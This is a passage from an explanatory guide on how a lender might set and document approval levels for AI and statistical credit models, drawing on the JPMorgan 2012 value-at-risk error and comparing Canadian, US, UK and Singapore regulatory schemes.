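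So far every error has counted equally, but approving somebody who then defaults usually costs a lender more than refusing somebody who would have repaid. Suppose the regression's 744 wrong decisions consist of 300 bad approvals and 444 bad refusals, and the trees' 723 consist of 360 bad approvals and 363 bad refusals. If a bad approval costs the lender £4,000 and a bad refusal costs £400 in lost profit, the regression's mistakes cost about £1.38 million and the trees' about £1.59 million. With these error counts, the regression's mistakes cost less whenever a bad approval costs more than 1.35 times as much as a bad refusal.

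These costs are the lender's own. A wrongly refused applicant may lose a car she needs for work, or borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate, and the £400 includes none of that. If the approver gives her loss enough weight, the trees become the better choice because they produce 81 fewer wrong refusals. But applicants the trees wrongly refuse may find it harder to learn what went wrong, and the lender can't include that difficulty in the table without putting a value on it.

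## How approval levels are set and documented

A lender that knows how many errors each model makes, before and after review, still has to decide who may accept those errors and on what evidence. An approval level is a tier that specifies both in advance, so analysts who want to use the boosted trees can't choose an approver who is likely to agree.

### From registration to re-approval

The lender registers a system, rates it and assigns it an approval level. Analysts then gather evidence, a validator examines the system, and the approver approves it for use with conditions. The lender then monitors the system and approves it again if something important changes.

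Registration means adding the system to an inventory, a central list of the models the lender is building or using. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* describes the inventories that Singapore's regulator found at banks in 2024. They generally recorded each system's purpose, permitted uses, type, output, risk rating and approvals, as well as any waivers from normal policy. They also listed the owner, developers, users and validators, and the other systems that fed the model or depended on it. An inventory helps a bank hold staff to a system's approved use. A model approved for one country isn't automatically approved for another, where the data and assumptions may differ. Likewise, approval of the boosted trees for personal loans wouldn't cover mortgages.

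Staff may leave a system out of the inventory because they don't think of it as AI. Banks commonly treat a logistic regression as both AI and ordinary statistics, for example, and some let their model risk staff make the final decision. The lender could avoid the argument by registering anything that scores or refuses applicants, including the old rule about bank accounts less than seven months old.

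The lender's risk team, not the analysts who built the system, should then rate its complexity, its impact and the lender's reliance on it. In the Singapore review, a few banks wrote separate definitions of impact for each business function, and most banks had a process for checking that old ratings still applied.

Most of the banks required developers to document the data, the training, the choice of model, the explanation methods and the fairness tests. The training record could include the code, the settings and the random number used to start the process, so that somebody else could rebuild the same model. Most gave developers templates, typically designed by model risk staff, and the templates could require more for systems with higher ratings. Most also set minimum performance levels, which developers and validators had to agree on. A bank should set these levels before testing, because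 a threshold that analysts choose after seeing the results proves little.

Validation varied more between banks. According to *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, one bank sent every AI system to independent validators and adjusted the depth of their work to the risk. Most of the others used independent validators only for riskier systems and relied on peer review for the rest, usually by another development team in the same reporting line. Peer review can find coding mistakes, but a colleague who reports to the same manager is poorly placed to recommend stopping the project. The lender should reserve peer review for systems that don't affect applicants.

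Before launch, some banks also checked that human oversight and backup arrangements were in place and that users had learned the system's limits. After launch, banks compared performance with set thresholds. Some had one threshold for an early warning and further thresholds for retraining or rebuilding the model. A major rebuild needed fresh validation and approval, but retraining on newer data might need only a performance check. A performance check alone is a little lenient for the boosted trees, because retraining could change which inputs matter most. The lender should also repeat a small test of its underwriters.

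### Permission to develop and permission to use

The ICO's 2020 draft referred to approval levels for "developing or using" AI, and the lender should treat these as two decisions. If the approver first sees the boosted trees when they are ready for launch, the lender has already spent months on them and will find it hard to reject them. An earlier decision is much easier to reverse.

When analysts ask for permission to develop a model, the approver should ask why a simpler one won't do, which data they need, who will review the outputs, and what those reviewers will see. Permission would let the analysts train and test the model on past loans, but not use it on live applications. The approval should also state what result would end the project. For example, the lender could agree to stop unless the trees make at least 50 fewer errors than the regression on 10,000 past loans. Otherwise the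 committee may come to treat permission to develop the model as a partial commitment to approve its use.

A trial can come between the two. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* reports that most banks had clear policies for trials of generative AI, typically with limits on length and number of users. The lender could run the boosted trees for eight weeks without showing anyone the scores, then compare the scores with its underwriters' decisions. If underwriters see the scores, the trial can affect applicants, so it needs permission to use even if only two underwriters take part.

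### A four-level scheme

This scheme is illustrative, and official schemes define their levels differently. It covers the lender's three candidates. Each use of a model has its own approval level, so the scheme also includes a second, less risky use of the language model.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Language model that drafts a monthly summary of complaints for managers | Regression that scores loan applications | Boosted trees that score loan applications | Language model that reads bank statements and recommends a decision |
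| Approver | Complaints manager | Head of lending | Model committee | Model committee and a senior executive |
| Required expertise | Complaints handling; a language-model specialist must also agree | Lending and basic statistics | Two specialists who can test boosted trees and didn't build these, and an experienced underwriter | As level 3, but with language-model specialists and a data protection adviser |
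| Evidence | Peer review and a comparison of 50 summaries with the original complaints | Independent validation and results on a later year's loans | As level 2, plus results from simpler challenger models | As level 3, plus the rate of false summaries and results from a regression that uses figures taken from the statements |
| Reviewer test | Managers find planted mistakes by checking the complaints | Underwriters identify the inputs behind a refusal and catch an agreed share of planted errors | Review leaves fewer wrong decisions than the model alone | As level 3, and underwriters do no worse when they see the model's written reasons |
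| Expiry | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |

The reviewer test at level 3 is easy to fail. If the boosted trees make 700 errors in 10,000 outputs and underwriters wrongly override 1% of the correct ones, as in the earlier example, the underwriters have to catch more than 13% of the model's errors to offset their own. If they wrongly override 3%, they have to catch 40%.

An expiry date forces someone to re-examine the system even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. Six months is too short to learn which borrowers will default, so a renewal at level 4 would have to rely on early missed payments, complaints and new reviewer tests. If that evidence doesn't justify renewal, the approval should lapse.

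### Turning ratings into levels

The lender needs a rule for combining its ratings into an approval level. Suppose it rates complexity, impact and reliance from 1 to 4. Complexity is 1 if a person could work out an output by hand within ten minutes, and 4 if nobody could work it out in a lifetime. Impact is 4 if the system can affect whether somebody gets a loan. Reliance is 1 if staff also read all the original material, and 4 if nobody checks the output.

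| System | Complexity | Impact | Reliance | Total | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, complaint summaries | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Regression, loan scores | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Boosted trees, loan scores | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Language model, loan recommendations | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

Adding the scores gives the complaint summaries and the regression the same total, 7, although they need different approvers. The language model needs an approver who knows how such models fail, but a bad summary wouldn't cause anyone to be refused a loan. The regression needs an approver with authority over lending who can judge the harm of a wrongful refusal, though almost anyone at the lender could learn how it works. Multiplying the scores doesn't distinguish the two systems either, since both products are 8. Twelve of the 64 possible combinations add up to 7, so an approver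 can learn very little from the total about why a system is risky.

Some organisations may prefer to use the highest score, so that a low score can't cancel out a high one. That is safer, but here it sends all four systems to level 4. Any model that affects loan decisions has an impact of 4, so the lender's analysts would face the same approval process for the regression as for the boosted trees and have no reason to prefer the simpler model. Of the 64 possible combinations, 37 have a highest score of 4, so the top committee would spend much of its time on systems that don't need its review.

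A two-way grid separates expertise from authority. The lender chooses the row by the model's complexity and the column by its impact or reliance, whichever is higher.

| | Impact and reliance both 1 or 2 | Impact or reliance 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity 1 or 2 | Level 1: manager of the team that will use it | Level 2: head of lending |
| Complexity 3 | Level 1, if a model specialist also agrees | Level 3: model committee |
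| Complexity 4 | Level 1, if a specialist in that type of model also agrees | Level 4: model committee and a senior executive |

The complaint summaries now go to the complaints manager and a language-model specialist for approval, while the regression goes to the head of lending. The specialist must be able to block the system, because a manager can ignore advice.

The grid still depends on honest scores, and reliance is the easiest to understate. A lender relies on a model almost completely if the person checking its outputs can't follow the model and rarely catches its errors, yet analysts can score reliance as 2 because a person checks every output. Understating reliance would matter for a complex model that decides which customers get a reminder call, where impact might be only 2, but it wouldn't change the level of a loan model, whose impact already puts it in the right-hand column.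 A sensible default is to score reliance as 4 until a test shows that reviewers catch errors.

### What the approval record should contain

The approval record is much shorter than the developers' documentation. It should let somebody who joins the lender in three years see what the committee allowed, why, and what would make it reconsider. This fictional example is for the boosted trees.

| Item | Entry |
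|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Score applications for personal loans up to £15,000. An underwriter reviews every score. Not for joint applications or people with less than a year of credit history. |
| Alternatives rejected | A regression (800 errors on 10,000 past loans) and an EBM (760). The trees made 700. |
| Reason for added complexity | Expected wrong decisions after review are 527 with the trees, 624 with the regression and 626 with the EBM. |
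| Explanation method | SHAP values to help underwriters choose which inputs to check, and a tool for changing an entry and rerunning the model. |
| Evidence that reviewers can challenge outputs | Underwriters caught 38 of 100 planted errors with the trees, 45 with the regression and 42 with the EBM. They wrongly overrode 9 of 900 correct outputs with the trees and 18 with each of the others. |
| Dissent | The validator advised refusal because all the test loans came from years of low unemployment. |
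| Conditions | No underwriter reviews more than 40 applications a day. The risk team repeats the planted-error test within three months. |
| Exceptions | Eleven inputs from a credit agency have no business justification yet. This waiver ends on 30 June. |
| Re-approval triggers | A new data source, product or type of applicant; a catch rate below 30%; unemployment above 6%. |

A committee member could check the main claim in a few minutes. The trees make 700 errors, and underwriters catch 38% of them, leaving 434. Wrong overrides add 93, for a total of 527 wrong decisions, compared with the regression's 624. But 100 planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If underwriters actually caught 28% of the trees' errors, the trees' total would be 597, still below 624. If they also caught 55% of the regression's errors instead of 45%, its total would fall to 544, fewer than the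 trees'. The committee might reasonably ask for a larger test before approving.

The documentation areas listed in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* don't include evidence that reviewers can challenge outputs. A lender that copied the Singapore banks' templates would therefore document its model thoroughly but would have to add its own evidence on whether its underwriters can use it safely.

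Dissent is worth recording because it can become a trigger for a later review. The validator was worried about unemployment, so the committee approved the model but agreed to review it again if unemployment passed 6%. Without a record of the validator's concern, a later committee might not know why the threshold was 6%, or might drop it. Recording dissent also makes it easier for a specialist to object, since the objection stays on file even if the vote goes the other way.

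*Response to Consultation*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), proposes a similar record. AIUC was replying to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC wants firms to record the version they assessed, the "operating envelope" within which they may use it, unresolved findings, the person accountable for the decision, expiry dates, and the system's current status, such as conditionally approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. AIUC cites controls from its own standard, so it has an interest in more documented assurance, but a status field is useful and takes little effort. An underwriter could see at once that the lender had restricted a model whose scores were still appearing on her screen.

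AIUC lists many changes that should prompt a new assessment, including changes to the model, its data, its permitted users, the scale of use and the arrangements for human oversight. Changes to oversight are easy to miss. If the lender raises each underwriter's daily load from 40 applications to 60, the model's 500 trees stay the same. But the time per application falls from about 11 minutes to seven and a half, so the reviewer test that supported the approval no longer reflects how underwriters work.

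Less formal records are enough for some uses. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) asks state agencies to record what people must review in an AI system's output, who may review it and who gives final approval. It says existing steps, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, often suffice, and a separate review log is optional. That would suit the complaint summaries but not the boosted trees, because an underwriter closes the application whether or not she has looked for an error.

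### Whether seniority supplies understanding

Sending complex models to more senior people assumes that they will notice or ask about things that junior people miss. JPMorgan Chase's experience in 2012 is a reason to doubt this. The US bank lost at least $6.2 billion that year on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and the bank's own investigation both examined the approval of a new model for value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day. The bank used a 95% level, which means that losses should exceed the estimate on only about one day in 20.

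The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office. In January 2012 they helped push the bank's overall VaR above its $125 million limit. According to the Senate subcommittee, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million after staff told him an improved model was coming. The bank's independent Model Review Group approved the new model at the end of the month, and the investment office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) describes the office's judgment, execution and escalation in the first quarter of that year as poor.

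In its full report, published in January 2013, the bank explained that staff had run the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data by hand. One formula contained a mistake. To measure how much a rate had changed, it should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum:

$$\frac{110 - 100}{(110 + 100)/2} \approx 9.5\% \qquad \frac{110 - 100}{110 + 100} \approx 4.8\%$$

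The mistake halved every measured change, so the portfolio looked less volatile than it was. The bank thought this had probably lowered VaR but couldn't say exactly how much. The reviewers had noticed that the manual process was prone to error and had asked the investment office to automate it, but nobody checked whether the office had done so.

beSpacific's *NYT* (2013) quotes the New York Times's description of the bank's report as outlining a breakdown "at the highest levels of management". Senior people were involved, then, and so was an independent group of specialists. The formula wasn't too complex for any of them. An analyst with a calculator could have found the mistake by redoing one row, if somebody had told the analyst to do it.

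The JPMorgan case therefore shows a difficulty with complexity-based approval. Approval by someone more senior wouldn't have corrected the formula, and a rule based on parameters might have put the model in a low tier. Counting the steps across all the spreadsheets would have worked better. Incentives mattered too, because the investment office was under pressure over a limit and wanted the lower figure. A useful rule would require a bank to run the old and new models side by side, and explain the difference, before approving a model that relaxes a limit on the people who proposed it. JPMorgan would then have had to explain why its estimate of risk had halved without a similar cut in its positions.

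A senior executive can refuse a profitable system, fund better validation, or delay a launch, and she doesn't depend on the analysts for her next promotion. She may also not need to understand boosted trees to judge the evidence, because the questions it raises are about lending and fairness as much as statistics. For example, if the record shows that underwriters catch 38% of planted errors, she can ask whether that is good enough and what happens to the other 62%.

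However, the executive can judge only the evidence that specialists give her. If they present a misleading test, she may accept it for much the same reason that an underwriter accepts a score. The lender can reduce this risk by separating the roles. The validator decides whether the evidence is sound and can block approval if it isn't. The executive decides whether the lender should accept what the evidence shows, but she shouldn't be able to overrule a finding that a formula is wrong.

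The lender could also give each approver a short test before they sign, asking them to name the model's most important known weakness, describe an applicant for whom it is likely to be wrong, and say what result would lead them to withdraw it. If an executive can't do this, the lender needs to brief them better or find another approver. A small lender may have nobody who can validate a language model. AIUC recommends outside assessors where a firm lacks competence or independence, though the firm must still decide whether the risk is acceptable.

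### Splitting, routine sign-off and delay

Analysts can avoid a high approval level by splitting a system into parts and registering them separately. The lender's analysts might register the language model as a tool that writes a "financial stability rating" from an applicant's bank statements and claim that it makes no decisions. They would then add the rating to the regression as a thirteenth input and ask the head of lending to approve a simple model at level 2. The language model would then affect loan decisions without having passed level 4.

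To prevent this, the lender should rate the whole process from the applicant's data to the decision, and give it at least the approval level of the part that requires the highest level. The inventory helps because it lists each model's inputs. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* notes that a few banks used their inventories to identify and monitor such dependencies, and one linked its list of AI models to its records of data and technology.

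Some splits are real improvements, though, and the lender shouldn't penalise them. An underwriter can check a salary figure that the language model extracted from a statement, but not a stability rating of 6.2. The lender could allow a lower level when reviewers can verify everything that passes from one part to the next and tests show that they do.

Routine sign-off is a problem at higher approval levels too. If the model committee meets for two hours a month and has ten systems on its agenda, each gets 12 minutes, about as long as an underwriter spends on one application. Members may start to approve whatever the validator has passed. By State of Oregon's standard, a reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". This standard may encourage care with a single document, but a committee member can say the same sincerely about a model she hasn't understood.

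The lender should send fewer systems to the committee, and one advantage of the grid is that it sends fewer than the highest-score rule does. The lender can also ask each member to write down a decision and one reason before the discussion, so that members don't just follow the chair. The risk team could occasionally submit a fictional system with a serious flaw, such as test loans that also appear in the training data, to see whether the committee finds it. If a committee has never refused or returned a system, the lender should check whether that is because its analysts do good work, as it may be, or because the committee misses problems.

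Delaying approval can also lead to wrong decisions. In the fictional record, the trees make 97 fewer wrong decisions than the regression for every 10,000 applications. If the lender receives 1,000 applications a week, a ten-week approval process therefore results in about 97 more wrong decisions than using the trees from the start. The delay may still be worthwhile if one in five proposed models has a fault that would cause far more, but somebody should compare the errors the delay causes with those it prevents.

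The harm from delay can be greater when a model in use needs correcting. Suppose analysts find that the regression gives too much weight to a missed payment, but the committee can't consider the change for six weeks. Until then, the lender will keep refusing applicants for a reason it knows is wrong. The lender should let the risk team suspend a model or narrow its use immediately, and require approval only to restore the model or extend its use. The head of lending could approve an urgent correction for 30 days while a validator examines it.

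Other changes can be approved in advance. Some of the Singapore banks let certain models, such as fraud detectors, update automatically within fixed limits. A bank might allow retraining on recent data but forbid changes to the model's structure. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one when the firm can show which parts of the system a change doesn't affect. If the lender changes only the wording of its explanation screen, it can repeat the reviewer test without repeating the model's accuracy tests.

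A deadline for the committee would also help, but the lender must decide what happens when the committee misses it. Automatic approval would encourage analysts to submit long documents just before a holiday. It would be safer to send the application to a named executive, who must decide within a week or explain the delay in writing. The lender keeps using the regression until the executive decides.

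## Approval levels in existing rules

Few official rules specify who must approve an AI system. Canada's directive for federal departments does, and the approver depends mainly on how much a decision affects people. Financial regulators in several countries have asked firms to consider a model's complexity, but they let firms choose the approver. Most of these rules would therefore allow the lender's four-level scheme, though none would require it.

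### Canada's federal government

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. An administrative decision, such as whether to grant a permit, is an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department can't avoid it by having a person make the final decision.

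Before launch, the senior official in charge of the programme must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is a scored questionnaire, and publish the result. The score puts the system in one of four levels. These were the requirements as the directive stood in April 2024:

| Level | Likely impact of the decision | Who approves the system | Training for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, often reversible and brief | Nobody | None |
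| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Nobody | Documentation on the system's design and functions |
| III | High, possibly hard to reverse and ongoing | Deputy head | Documentation and compulsory courses |
| IV | Very high, often irreversible and perpetual | Treasury Board | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |

A deputy head is usually the most senior civil servant in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. The directive provides for a review every two years, so a department should check the latest version before relying on these levels.

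Systems at Levels I and II need no special approval, but the official in charge must still complete the assessment, test the system for bias, monitor its results, and update the assessment if the system's functions or scope change. Outside experts must review higher-impact systems, and the department must publish their review or a plain summary. At Level IV, the department must consult at least two experts unless it publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

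At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The directive requires enough training for staff to "review, explain and oversee" the system, with more training at higher levels. This addresses the concern behind complexity-based approval, but a department could train all its staff and still not know whether they catch errors. The lender's planted-error test would provide evidence of whether they do.

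The directive covers systems in use and excludes those in test environments, so it doesn't require separate permission to develop a system. A department has to involve its lawyers from the concept stage, but ministers might not consider a Level IV system until the department has built it.

### How the Canadian questionnaire treats opacity

The questionnaire asks whether the algorithm will be difficult to interpret or explain, and whether it will be a trade secret. Answering yes to either question adds a few points to a total that can exceed 100. The level depends on the total as a percentage of the maximum. Level I ends at 25%, Level II at 50% and Level III at 75%.

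If a difficult explanation adds 3 points out of a possible 150, it raises a system's score by two percentage points, which changes the approver only if the score was already close to a boundary between levels. A system that would otherwise score 40% rises to 42% and stays at Level II, where it needs no special approval. One that would otherwise score 50% rises to 52% and moves to Level III, where it needs the deputy head's approval.

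If the lender were a federal department, its regression and its boosted trees would probably get the same level, because both would affect the same applicants in the same way and most of the answers about impact would match. The questionnaire would identify a system whose decisions matter, but it would give the department little reason to ask whether a simpler model would be adequate.

### US banks

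US bank regulators treat complexity as a source of risk but set no approval levels. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance whose guiding principle was effective challenge. According to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

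The Federal Reserve and the other agencies separate a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, the number or importance of its assumptions, poor inputs, and limited data. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and on exposure, meaning how much the output matters to the bank's business. A bank can measure exposure by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. The overall model risk is the inherent risk considered in the context of materiality.

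A bank can judge a model immaterial based on its exposure and purpose alone. The bank may then need only to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. For example, a large bank might use boosted trees to decide which customers get a reminder call, and a 12-input regression to score a $20 billion loan portfolio. The trees are far more complex, but the bank could reasonably treat them as immaterial and put most of its effort into the regression.

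The agencies say that the rigour of testing should match both a model's complexity and its materiality, so if the bank replaced the regression with boosted trees, it should test them more rigorously. SR 26-2 refers to the time before and after a bank approves a model, but it doesn't specify who should approve it. It recommends clear responsibilities and attention to conflicts of interest, for example between the people who develop models and those who validate them.

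The guidance leaves banks more freedom than the lender's scheme in two respects. The agencies say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective it is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. They also accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that does this should set a date for finishing the validation, because the temporary arrangement may otherwise become permanent.

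The guidance also limits its coverage by defining a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple arithmetic, such as ordinary spreadsheet calculations, and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The inherited rule that refuses people whose bank accounts are less than seven months old would therefore probably fall outside the guidance, although it can lead to a loan refusal just as the boosted trees can.

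JPMorgan Chase's value-at-risk model would probably count as a model because it applied statistical theory, even though staff ran it in spreadsheets. Its purpose would also give it a high risk rating, because the agencies generally consider models used to manage financial risk exposures riskier. But a bank that read the exclusion for spreadsheet arithmetic too broadly could overlook the kind of formula that went wrong in JPMorgan's model.

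SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative AI. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking practices. A bank therefore has good reason to record who approved a model and why, but SR 26-2 doesn't require it to.

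### UK and Canadian banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, gives complexity a more explicit role. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, expects banks to sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity. When a bank judges the complexity of newer methods, it may consider how interpretable and explainable they are. The statement applies to UK banks and similar firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so it doesn't usually cover small lenders.

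Under SS1/23, a bank's policies should identify the committees or individuals who may approve models. The regulator doesn't specify which committee each tier needs, so a bank could send complex models to specialists and high-impact ones to executives, as in the lender's grid.

Under guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, Canada's federal banking regulator will expect institutions to give each model a risk rating, based partly on its complexity and autonomy, and to manage higher-risk models more strictly. Complexity will therefore count for more at Canadian banks than in Canadian government departments, where being hard to explain adds only a few points to a model's score on a questionnaire.

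### Singapore's financial firms

Singapore's approach began with three dimensions that together determine what the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) calls risk materiality. Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence* summarises how MAS described them in 2024. Impact covers the effect on customers, the bank and other stakeholders. Complexity is how complex the AI model or system is. Reliance takes into account how much autonomy the bank gives the AI and how far people are involved. Risk materiality is broader than materiality in SR 26-2, which leaves out complexity.

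MAS proposed formal guidelines in November 2025. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the draft would require firms to use at least these three dimensions to assess both inherent risk (the risk before any controls) and residual risk (the risk that remains after them). The complexity of the lender's boosted trees would raise the inherent risk, while good evidence that underwriters catch errors would lower the residual risk.

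The lender would have to decide whether inherent or residual risk sets the approval level. If residual risk does, analysts have a reason to exaggerate how well the controls work, because a favourable assessment gets them an easier approver. It would be safer to choose the approver by inherent risk and let that person decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. Good controls would then help the model get approved without changing who has to approve it.

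MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. The first phase starts on 7 October 2027 and the second on 7 October 2028, though one newspaper gives 8 October 2028 for the second. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists oversight and risk management systems in the first phase, and life-cycle controls and capability in the second.

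A firm must therefore be able to rate its AI systems a year before the regulator expects the full testing and monitoring based on those ratings. Waiting for the second phase would be unwise, since the first year's ratings will show which systems need the most work. If the lender operated in Singapore, it could start by measuring how well underwriters challenge its existing loan model.

The guidelines make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk, with clear accountability. The Business Times reports that firms may use their existing governance structures if these provide adequate oversight, and need not create a committee just for AI. Neither its report nor The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* mentions a required approver for individual systems. If the guidelines don't require one, that would be consistent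 with the regulator's 2018 principles, which leave the choice of approver to the firm.

The role of complexity in the final guidelines is less clear. MAS named it alongside impact and reliance when it announced the draft, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). The Straits Times reports that firms should now consider factors such as the consequences of poor performance and the system's autonomy, which resemble impact and reliance. Because the newspaper's summary only gives examples, it is weak evidence that MAS dropped complexity, and a firm should check the guidelines themselves before removing complexity from its ratings.

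The final guidelines allow light treatment of some very complex models. According to The Straits Times, basic policies are enough when poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm to the firm, its customers or other stakeholders. The examples are drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials, and staff often use language models for such work. The regulator expects much closer scrutiny of AI in credit decisions, whatever type of model the firm uses.

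### The schemes side by side

The table includes the ICO's 2020 draft because it linked approval to complexity more directly than any of the later schemes.

| Scheme | What sets the tier | Does complexity count? | Who approves | Does it bind? | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | Impact of the decision | Slightly, through the questionnaire | Nobody at Levels I and II, deputy head at III, Treasury Board at IV | Yes, on the federal institutions it covers | In force (levels as of April 2024) |
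| SR 26-2, US banks | No fixed tiers; inherent risk and materiality guide the scrutiny | Yes, as part of inherent risk | The bank decides | No | Issued in April 2026 |
| SS1/23, UK banks | Materiality and complexity | Yes | The bank names its approvers | Supervisory expectation | In effect since May 2024 |
| E-23, Canadian financial institutions | A risk rating with several factors | Yes, as one factor | The institution decides | Supervisory expectation | Takes effect in May 2027 |
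| MAS guidelines, Singapore | Risk, including consequences and autonomy | Yes in the draft; unclear from reports of the final version | The firm decides, under board and senior management oversight | Supervisory expectation | Issued on 7 October; phases start in 2027 and 2028 |
| ICO draft, UK data protection | Levels set "in relation to model complexity" | Yes | The organisation decides | No | Absent from the final guidance |

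Only the Canadian directive specifies who must approve a system, and the system's complexity can have little effect on who that is. The financial regulators use complexity mostly to decide how much testing or control a model needs. An organisation that requires more senior approval for a complex model therefore goes beyond these rules and should be able to justify the policy without relying on them.

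### The objection to complexity

The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026) responded to the Singapore draft on behalf of its members. It supported the regulator's aims but urged caution about making complexity a primary factor in how firms categorise risk. Its members have an interest in the outcome because they would pay for the extra validation and wait for the extra approvals. A firm could accept ASIFMA's objection and still use complexity as a secondary factor.

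A simple calculation shows why the objection has force. The expected harm from a system in a year is roughly

$$H = n \times q \times c$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs, $q$ is the share that are still wrong after review, and $c$ is the average harm from each wrong one. An impact rating describes $n$ and $c$. Complexity can affect only $q$, and $q$ can't exceed 1.

The language model drafts a monthly summary of complaints. If 10% of its 12 summaries a year are wrong after review, and each mistake costs £500, the expected harm is £600 a year. Even if every summary were wrong, the harm would be only £6,000. The regression makes 624 wrong decisions in every 10,000 applications, which at £1,000 per mistake is £624,000 of harm. A rule that required a more senior approver for the language model than for the regression, because the language model has billions of parameters, would direct senior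 attention to the wrong system.

The figures are invented, and a bad summary could do more than £500 of harm if it hid a pattern of unlawful refusals. But complexity would have to change $q$ enormously to outweigh the gap in impact between these two uses.

### What an impact rating misses

Impact works well for comparing different uses of AI, but it can't distinguish between two models for the same use, such as the lender's regression and boosted trees. If impact alone set the approval level, analysts could switch from the regression to the boosted trees without a stricter review.

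An approver can't tell from complexity alone which model has the higher $q$. In the lender's fictional approval record, the boosted trees had the lower $q$, but the committee knew this only because it had asked for challenger models and a test of underwriters. Complexity is a good reason to ask for that evidence, because an underwriter's failure to find errors in a model with 500 trees is weak evidence that the model has few.

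Impact also depends on whose losses count. The Canadian directive covers effects on people and society, whereas SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and measures exposure by importance to the bank. Suppose a large US bank uses a model to decide who gets emergency loans from a $5 million programme for people who can't pay their rent. The bank might call the model immaterial because the programme is a tiny part of its business, even though a wrongly refused applicant could lose her home. A lender should therefore rate the harm to the most seriously affected person separately from its own losses, and either rating should be enough to put the model in a high tier.

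Rating impact also requires judgement. In the Canadian scheme, the difference between moderate and high impact can decide whether anyone has to approve the system, and the programme that wants the system completes the assessment. Publishing the result gives outsiders a chance to object. A private lender is unlikely to publish its ratings, so someone independent of the project should set or check them. Counting inputs and steps leaves less room for argument, although earlier examples show that analysts can still mislead by choosing what to count.

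### Using both

In the lender's grid, impact determines how much authority the approver needs and complexity determines how much expertise, which is the case for using both. SS1/23 already calls for banks to consider the two together, and SR 26-2 calls for testing that matches both, so a firm that uses both is following established supervisory practice even if it sets its own approval levels.

An invented inventory of 40 systems shows the effect on workload:

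| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 6 |
| Complex | 16 | 4 |

If systems go to the model committee based on complexity alone, the committee reviews 20 systems. Sixteen of them can do little harm, and the committee never sees the six simple systems with high impact. If systems go to the committee based on impact alone, it reviews ten, but the rule doesn't prompt it to examine the four complex ones more closely than the other six. If every system that is complex or high-impact goes to the committee, it reviews 26.

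Under the lender's grid, the committee sees only the four systems that are both complex and high-impact. The head of lending approves the six that are simple but high-impact. Managers approve the other 30, though a specialist must also agree to 16 of those. The committee can therefore spend more time on each case, and every high-impact system still gets senior approval.

The grid shifts work from the committee to specialists, which could become a problem as staff adopt more language models for routine writing. With 30 more such tools, a complexity-only rule would send 50 systems to the committee. The grid would still send four, but specialists would have to agree to the other 46, which are low-impact.

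The lender could reduce that number by approving some low-impact uses as a group. It could follow the model of Singapore's basic policies, which include restrictions such as a ban on entering confidential or client information. A specialist could approve one policy for drafting internal emails, and staff could then use any tool that met its conditions without a new decision. The monthly complaint summaries would still need their own approval because they contain customer information.

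## Generative models, agents and purchased systems

A complexity score can distinguish a regression from 500 boosted trees, but not one use of a language model from another. In the lender's scheme, a model scores 4 if nobody could work out one of its outputs by hand in a lifetime. Working out one output of the language model that reads bank statements would take 11 million years. Even for a much smaller model with 100 million parameters, a request of 100 tokens would take more than 3,000 years. To score 3 on a request that short, a model would need fewer than about 2.5 million parameters, far fewer than any model an office would use to write letters.

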